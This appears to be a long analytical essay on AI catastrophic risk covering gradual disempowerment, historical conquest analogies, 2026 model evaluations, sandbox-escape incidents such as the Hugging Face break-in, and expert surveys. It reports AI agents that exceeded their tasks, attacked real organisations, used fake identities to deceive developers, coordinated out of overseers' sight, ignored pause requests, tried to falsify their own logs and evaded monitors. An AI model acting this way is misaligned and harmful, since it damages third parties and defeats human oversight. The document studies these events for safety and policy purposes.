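If a law required every delivery firm to keep managers in charge of important decisions, no firm would lose business to domestic rivals by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues favour rules like this but expect them to be mostly temporary. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

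### Small harms and public resistance

Ordinary AI harms might also add up to a collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, where a superintelligence causes one abrupt catastrophe, from accumulative risk, where smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates accumulative risk with an imagined world in 2040. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments drift into wars because they are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. None of this involves a superintelligence. It also differs from the future that Kulveit and colleagues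 describe, where the economy might keep booming while people lose their influence over it.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the world is now far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 grew from a local outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that crises spread quickly, but the world recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

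For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central controls like those on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she wants many specialised regulators to share information, much as financial regulators watch for dangers to the whole banking system. Her proposal partly supports critics who favour existing law, since privacy, consumer and competition authorities already deal with some of the harms she describes. However, none of these authorities is responsible for assessing the combined effect of those harms.

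Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts leave out resistance. They describe many ways that one problem can make another worse, but few ways that problems prompt people to fix them. People who saw their jobs and influence disappearing would organise against it. Even the expectation of advanced AI could change events, just as a false rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause it to fail by making customers withdraw their money.

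This is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and act together. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape politics and public opinion. That explains how resistance might fail but doesn't show that it would fail. Jedlička still sees danger, and thinks the worst disruption could come from social conflict over advanced AI before it arrives.

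He also cites Roland, a historian of war, who compares a new technology to an open door that people can choose to walk through or not. In the delivery example, each manager has that choice, but a manager who declines the technology loses customers unless competitors decline it too.

### Cortés in Mexico

Some writers compare a future AI takeover with European conquests, in which a few newcomers overcame much larger societies. Daniel Kokotajlo made this comparison in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020). Hernando Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's history textbook *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later he conquered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán.

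Cortés conquered the Aztecs with far more than 600 men, nearly all of them native allies. Kokotajlo's figures for the final assault in May 1521 are about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly one per cent of their own side, or less. Earlier in the war, the Spaniards had fled the capital with heavy losses and taken shelter in Tlaxcala, a city that was already thinking about rebelling against the Aztecs. Without such allies, they would very likely have lost.

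According to another chapter of the textbook, *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, the smallpox epidemic in Tenochtitlán helped Cortés as much as his military resources and strategy did. But smallpox also ravaged his allies in Tlaxcala, as Kokotajlo reports in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. The history he read gave no numbers, so he couldn't tell which side lost more people. Even equal losses among the native armies would have favoured the Spaniards, many of whom had survived smallpox as children.

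The role of superior capability is hard to isolate. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* says historians point to a combination of boldness, firepower, horses and divisions within the empires. Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire*, an article in a student history journal, explains how these could reinforce each other. The Aztecs left local rulers in place and controlled them through fear, so subject peoples had little loyalty to the empire. Spanish weapons and disease then destroyed the belief that the Aztecs were unbeatable. On this view, the weapons mattered partly because they made rebellion seem worthwhile.

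Kokotajlo's essay also discusses the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured important ports around the Indian Ocean in the early 1500s with much less help from European diseases. But a chain of ports is much less than an empire, so his success is weaker evidence that capability alone is enough to conquer a whole society.

Cortés's success suggests that an AI system might not have to be stronger than everyone else combined to take over. It might only need to be useful to one side in a human conflict. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs, and after the victory the Spaniards imposed their authority on these allies too. The online essay *cortes ai risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors* speculates that an AI faction with human allies might attack early for fear that a rival faction would seize the best resources first.

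There is no reason to think the Spaniards who conquered the Aztecs were more intelligent than them. The Spaniards had steel, ships and their civilisation's accumulated knowledge, and they could get reinforcements from across the sea. An AI system would have to get equivalent advantages from us. Famous conquests are also a biased sample, because most people have never heard of the failures. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland through Florida, and only four of them survived.

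### How to choose a comparison

Suppose a sceptic lists a hundred important inventions and finds that none ended humanity. Someone more worried lists ten invasions by better-armed foreigners and finds that the local people lost their independence in seven. For the same AI system, the first list suggests a 0% risk and the second a 70% risk. Reading more history wouldn't settle the matter, because the two people disagree about whether superintelligence is more like an invention or an invader. Arbital calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis".

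An analogy can still refute an overly general claim. Corporations show that a powerful agent whose goals differ from ours doesn't always destroy us. Cortés shows that a small group can bring down an empire if it finds enough allies. Neither case establishes how likely an AI catastrophe is.

It is more useful to ask what produced the outcome in the earlier case and whether the same cause would apply to AI. Corporations have stayed within limits largely because they need many people to cooperate with them, and researchers can measure whether that is changing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. If labour's share falls a long way while the other two figures rise, the good record of human-run corporations will be a much weaker guide to what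 comes next.

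## What tests of AI models and the incidents of 2026 show

Researchers can test AI systems directly, as well as compare them with companies or conquistadors. In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several real organisations, which gave researchers evidence that tests could not have provided. The tests and the break-ins both bear on whether models become harder to control as they become more capable. If they don't, the precautions that work today may keep working, and ordinary law may be enough.

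A more capable model can be harder to control because it oversteps its instructions more often, because it does more damage when it oversteps, or because people find the overstepping harder to notice. These can change separately, so a new model can overstep less often than the last one and still be more dangerous when it does.

### What the newest models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, broke in on every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

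AISI had planted no weakness for the models to find, and it gave them a goal but no method. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a successful run took GPT-6 Astra a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The cost of the same break-in therefore fell by about 60% between the two models.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can break into any well-defended organisation. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it measured.

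This test shows how much damage a disobedient model could do. It doesn't show whether the models would disobey, because they were doing what AISI had asked.

Persuasion also matters for control, because AI systems could persuade the people who oversee them. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are a better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion than debates are, because donors give up their own money. Still, someone who donates to a good cause isn't necessarily acting against their own interests, and a security officer has more reason to be suspicious than a donor does.

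High test scores don't always turn into practical results. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which help from AI models gave novices no significant advantage in a biology laboratory. The models dated from mid-2025, so current ones might do better. But the trial is a good reason not to assume that a model that answers questions about dangerous biology can make a beginner competent at the laboratory work.

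### Whether stronger models overstep more often

In July, AISI said that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations. AISI defines cheating as doing something forbidden or outside the task's scope to reach the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

AISI then built a simulation to test whether models would overstep by carrying out a supply chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the real target uses. The software the models could attack this way was outside the scope of their security test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, the oldest of the three, in none. Astra created fake identities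 to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Even when AISI tightened the instructions to permit attacks only on a list of local systems, Astra occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

These percentages count only completed attacks, so a model too weak to finish one would score zero however often it tried. Part of the rise from 0% to 29.2% may therefore come from greater skill. But AISI also says that Astra engaged in various kinds of unauthorised attack activity more often than the older models, so skill may not explain the whole rise.

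Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of these attacks, but companies pay for agents that work alone, so often nobody will be there to answer.

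OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite trend. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, reports that OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in one simulation of 54,218 tasks. In another test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Astra's 34 flags still included one case in which it extracted a login credential and used it to read private messages, and another in which it changed a script to get round a safeguard.

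The two sets of results are compatible. AISI gave the models a hacking task with the safeguards off, while OpenAI's simulation covered a much wider range of work. A model may respect limits in an office but ignore them in a hard security exercise. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its new model behaves well, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability in every setting.

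Astra's 34 flags are about one for every 1,600 tasks. If customers gave it a million such tasks a day, there would be around 630 serious flags daily. Halving the rate would reduce that total only if use of the model less than doubled.

Anthropic has seen improvement too. After its model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real organisations during an exercise, Anthropic simulated the situation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and another newer model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic thinks changes in training probably explain part of the improvement. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported mitigations for ten alignment failures.

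So more capable models are not necessarily more disobedient, and developers can often reduce a bad tendency once they know about it. That is encouraging for the critics who expect ordinary engineering to keep AI under control, but a 30% failure rate is far too high for anything that can do serious harm.

### Whether people can tell

A test is a poor guide to a model's behaviour if the model acts differently when it recognises the test. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, and OpenAI studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They counted covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. After they trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason before acting about rules against scheming, which means secretly pursuing other aims while appearing to be aligned, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

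The trained model's output also included more remarks that it might be in a test. When the researchers varied the model's awareness of being tested, covert actions became rarer with more awareness and more common with less. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

Recognising a simulation could also make a model behave worse, just as people do things in video games that they would never do in real life. AISI names this as the main limitation of its supply chain test. Anthropic is similarly cautious about its 80% and 30% figures because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

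Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they act. This has worked well so far because this reasoning is often surprisingly frank. But OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its chain-of-thought monitors when testers told them to. OpenAI has not reported that Astra does this without being told to, and it found Astra less likely overall than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Even so, developers have to rely more on a model's good behaviour when its reasoning is harder to monitor.

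Test results are better for sabotage, which would be a particularly worrying form of disobedience if AI systems are to help build their successors. AISI reported in April 2026 that none of the models it tested had sabotaged safety research unprompted. However, most of them sometimes continued sabotage that testers had already begun for them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Some of their tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

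The trouble had started two months earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving each other notes on a shared software service | |
| 26 May | Used the service to reach the internet | An internal team noticed some of this activity at around this time |
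| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the service | Investigated an alarm and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Rebuilt it, tightened access and restarted the tests |
| 8–9 July | Set up a new message board and got back online | |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
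| 19–21 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigated an alarm, stopped the tests, identified its agents as the attackers and said so publicly |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. But they believed that an automatic scorer would also check whether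 they had obtained the answer fairly, so they went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

This resembles instrumental convergence, because agents with many different tasks all looked for login credentials, wider access and information about the scorer. Some also volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail at their own tasks, because the results would be useful to the others. Nobody had told them to cooperate, but OpenAI thinks the habit may have spread from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

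These agents organised work on a scale that would be impressive for a company, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments. But they also ignored each other's requests to pause and got in each other's way, which falls short of the perfect cooperation Yudkowsky expects from copies of an AI system.

Some agents refused to take part in the attack, as employees might. One called it "clearly unethical" in its reasoning, and others tried to stop the transfer of private data. But refusal was a weak check. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and mostly went ahead because they thought it would help the group.

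The agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found clear interest in this in at least 20% of the records it examined, and successful falsification in about 7%, though only in small, obvious trials. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to fool the scorer. This is only partly reassuring, because a false record could also mislead a human reader.

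METR's investigation was more independent than a company's account of itself, but OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove non-public information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long records, and they admit the AI was often unreliable.

### Other organisations, similar mistakes

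The attack led Anthropic to check its own tests. It searched about 141,000 records and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August, while gathering records for METR, it found a fourth incident, from January. A wider search, which began with 481 million records, found nothing else as serious. In each case Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected to the internet.

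In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that this was part of the exercise, and it rarely questioned that assumption.

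Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote that everything around them was simulated, but it has since changed its view. When Anthropic edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model usually attacked anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task. People do this too, which is one reason organizations require someone else to approve an employee's expenses.

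An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, behaved somewhat better. It checked at length whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was not, and broke into other people's accounts. When it eventually recognised its mistake, it stopped at once. But this may have been luck, because it mostly carried on attacking when Anthropic reran the episode.

Between 25 and 28 July, just after OpenAI announced its involvement in the Hugging Face attack, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in all against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting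 malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

In September, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed files that weren't public. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

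### Were these failures of ordinary care?

The simplest explanation is that the testers were careless. They gave powerful hacking agents difficult or impossible tasks, switched off the safeguards, and didn't watch closely enough. The programmer Simon Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets in AISI's exercise.

OpenAI's record supports this reading. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The people who handled the July failure didn't know about the message board, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May. OpenAI was monitoring the reasoning of many of its models, but not of the ones in this test. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it had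 improved those monitors using what it learned from the attack. It also found that the instructions and controls in its public products could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

Negligence law covers cases like this. In 1947, the US judge Learned Hand proposed that a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose monitoring a test costs $100,000 and removes a 5% chance of $10 million in damage. The expected damage is $500,000, so a company that skips the monitoring is negligent. OpenAI could hardly argue that monitoring was too expensive or too hard to build, since the company already used it elsewhere.

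All four conditions that court remedies depend on held in July. Hugging Face still existed and could sue, money could make up for its losses, OpenAI could stop the conduct, and nobody doubts that OpenAI would have to obey a court. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police, but its chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. Negligence doesn't require malicious intent. It also doesn't require a sale, so a claim could still cover the model that did most of the damage, which was never a product.

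AISI made a similar mistake days after OpenAI's announcement, which weakens this reading. AISI is an expert public body whose job is to find dangerous behaviour, and it had less commercial reason to hurry. If it can misjudge what agents will do with an internet connection, safety can't depend on everyone being careful all the time. A defender of existing law could answer that this is why governments set standards for boilers and aircraft. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and, ideally, to let outsiders investigate the worst ones, which would bring their practice closer to aviation's.

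### Or an early form of losing control?

OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and says today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. The head of Anthropic's frontier red team, which looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models, told his staff to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident".

If loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or replace a system, none of these incidents qualifies. OpenAI stopped the tests within about a day of the alarm on 19 July and shut down the research model by 25 July. But for more than a week before the alarm, the people in charge didn't know what their agents were doing, so they could hardly have corrected it.

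The agents' response to OpenAI's repairs is the best evidence that something new was involved. OpenAI rebuilt the broken service and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up another message board and found another way onto the internet. An engineer who fixes a leaking pipe can usually rely on the repair, but someone trying to contain a capable agent also has to anticipate how it will try to get around the repair.

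Three of the four conditions under which capability becomes a different kind of risk were present in July. The agents worked without anyone approving each step, they obtained access that nobody had given them, and oversight was weak. The fourth condition, an aim large enough to make taking control worthwhile, was missing because these agents were only trying to pass a test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, including those of the main coordinators. Nothing suggests that the agents tried to keep themselves running for any larger purpose.

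Anthropic also found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in its four incidents, and no attempts to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. The incidents are therefore good evidence that agents will do harmful things nobody asked for in order to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that AI systems will develop goals of their own.

A capable enough agent can do a lot of damage even with a narrow goal. The July agents were only trying to pass a test, and about 700 of them entered another company's network to do it.

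The two readings are compatible because the same facts can show both that OpenAI was negligent and that agents are becoming harder to contain. A court could decide whether to award Hugging Face compensation without settling the second point, but a legislature would have to settle it to decide what to do about systems that don't exist yet.

### What the limited damage implies

People stopped some of the worst of these events. Hugging Face cut the agents off, a volunteer refused the malicious code, and OpenAI followed up an alarm. This is evidence that ordinary security and human judgement can work against current agents. But nobody stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its malicious package, and Anthropic discovered that attack only when it searched its records afterwards. AISI says the margin was narrow in several of its own cases and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier that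 would reliably stop a more capable agent.

The risk depends heavily on whether people can react before an agent does something they can't undo. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alarm that led OpenAI to act. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time to break into Zero Energy is 15.4 hours. At that speed, an agent could have broken into about 17 such networks, one after another, in those 11 days. Real networks differ from Zero Energy, and most have people watching them, but a faster attacker leaves defenders less time to react.

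Defenders can get faster too. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so if the alert comes early enough, people can still pause such a run well before it finishes.

Monitors can miss dangerous actions, though. Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. They missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Other safeguards would have caught it, including a separate set of monitors that can block actions as they happen. This is why OpenAI recommends several controls that work independently. Three safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in ten will together miss only one in a thousand if they fail independently, but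 one in ten if the same false story misleads all three.

Developers also have to think of a failure before they can test for it. Anthropic's pre-release checks found no sign of misbehaviour as serious as Mythos 5's, because nobody had tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. AISI calls detecting new kinds of failure an urgent and unsolved problem, and Anthropic cites the difficulty of such testing as one reason to slow development. Developers learned most of what they know about the July agents from an accident, and learning that way about a system people couldn't stop would be terrible.

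A developer's safeguards also protect people only from models it controls. AISI found that two recent models which anyone can download were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Whoever downloads such a model can run it without the developer's monitors. But Hugging Face benefited from one of these models in July, when it wanted AI to help analyse the attack. The safeguards on leading American models hindered this, so it used GLM 5.2, a downloadable Chinese model.

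## What experts, insiders and the public believe

Tests of today's models can't establish how a superintelligence would behave, so legislators also ask the people who build and study AI what they expect. Their views differ widely. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something comparably bad, and the answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

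### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind such numbers. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading AI conference. The 111 who replied rated how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

Of respondents, 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, 35% that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 51% that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control. The answers formed two clusters. People who expected AI to be a tool also tended to think that we can always turn it off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the other cluster thought of future AI as more like a species and expected it to develop those drives.

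This disagreement matters for the law, because a tool always has a user whom a court can order to stop.

The clusters overlap. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. That position is reasonable, because a risk can be overstated and still be serious enough to concern researchers.

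Field suspects that many sceptics have never encountered the arguments, and 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), only 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a safety fellowship. The correlations are also modest. The largest, between knowing about instrumental convergence and doubting that we can always turn AI off, is 0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers.

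Field also gave everyone a short text to read, either Stuart Russell on alignment or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Neither changed opinions significantly. The reading took only a few minutes, but the result is some evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the case. The worried experts, in turn, knew slightly less than the sceptics about ordinary machine learning.

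### Asking researchers for a number

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% responded, and the analysis included 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts asked them for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 26% of researchers put the risk at 25% or more.

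These estimates are rough and vary with the wording of the question. In 2022 the typical answer for the chance of catastrophe was 5% from AI advances in general but 10% from humans losing control of advanced AI, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. The second figure can't be higher if the answers are consistent, because losing control is one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts gives different versions of a question to different people, so the researchers were inconsistent as a group, though individuals need not have contradicted themselves. The 2024 survey has a similar inconsistency. The researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation.

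Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, declined to take the 2023 survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that for some of them respondents had to assume someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't describe how it would happen.

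Dietterich is right about the questions premised on such a machine, since a person who thinks it impossible cannot answer them honestly. His objection is weaker against the general extinction question, which is premised only on AI advancing. Anyone who found the idea absurd could write 0%, and some did. Still, asking people to estimate a danger can make it seem worth estimating, and someone who had never considered it might write 5% to be safe.

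Grace, who leads the surveys, defends them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest. Half of the respondents saw questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before any about extinction. Researchers who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else.

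Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same figure as the whole group, which is good evidence that activists didn't produce the result. It also supports another of Dietterich's complaints, that most respondents aren't doing a careful risk analysis. Grace accepts that the answers are rough guesses, but values them because they refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

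Most researchers worry more about other risks from AI than about extinction. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The 2024 respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should progress over the next five years, with 34% wanting faster progress, 34% slower, and 29% the current pace. Opinion may have changed since then, because Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a November survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. However, the two surveys asked different people, so comparing them is a poor way to measure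 change.

### How easily the public changes its mind

In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was likely to escape human control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

Many people who tell pollsters that doom from AI is "somewhat likely" may mean only about a one in ten chance. When AI Impacts asked about 570 Americans for the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, the median answer was 11%.

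The AI Impacts polls also tested whether arguments change these estimates. Each participant gave a probability, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave a probability again. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls the work "small and scrappy", and the results were confusing. In the first round, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them, although many said they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts thinks the drop was caused by the counterarguments it had listed under each argument, and it left these out of the main round of 500 people. In that round, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3%.

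One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling. People also gave substantially lower probabilities when they chose from buttons than when they used a slider or typed a number.

An appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument at raising participants' estimates of AI risk. One reader suggested this was because the text gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, and many participants had started with a higher estimate. The most effective arguments were about human processes getting out of hand, ahead of those about AI as a dangerous new agent or species. If a better study found the same, it would suggest that people find AI most frightening when it resembles dangers they already know.

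### Warnings from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026 and wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives choose sensible words for the press but express fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

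Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from today's models low.

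In November Alexandr Wang of Meta warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI and said they should not accept a "handover" of society to it. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that governments should force it to, Common Dreams reports.

Insiders know things that outsiders don't. They have used unreleased models, know how much oversight there is, and hear how colleagues talk informally. When Coxon says that models often recognise tests, he is describing what he sees in his daily work, and published experiments support this. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, though he feared what pressure would do later. He is somewhat more credible for volunteering the first point, since it weakens his own case.

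But nobody at these companies has observed a superintelligent system. Hubinger's 10% depends on how future systems will behave and how people will respond, and his job gives him more insight into the systems than into people's responses. Geoffrey Hinton called 10% a not unreasonable estimate, but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

### Interest, selection and shared belief

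Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings would be odd advertising, though some sceptics see such warnings that way because a product that might end the world sounds impressive. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He still has a financial interest because he owns equity in OpenAI, but his advice would probably reduce its value if anyone took it. Hubinger kept his job, but while his employer was preparing to sell shares to the public, he said it had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

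Wang gave up less by issuing his warning. He predicted that the kind of system his own laboratory is trying to build would succeed, and he did not commit Meta to anything. Whether companies also want safety rules as protection from rivals is a question for competition law. Money can also make people understate a danger. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

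Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, interviewed her and 11 other current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about half. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits the sample isn't representative, because it used its own contacts and spoke to a disproportionate number of safety staff. If a company had 2,000 researchers and only 1% of them expected disaster, those 20 people could still provide enough interviews for a video series and a month of news coverage.

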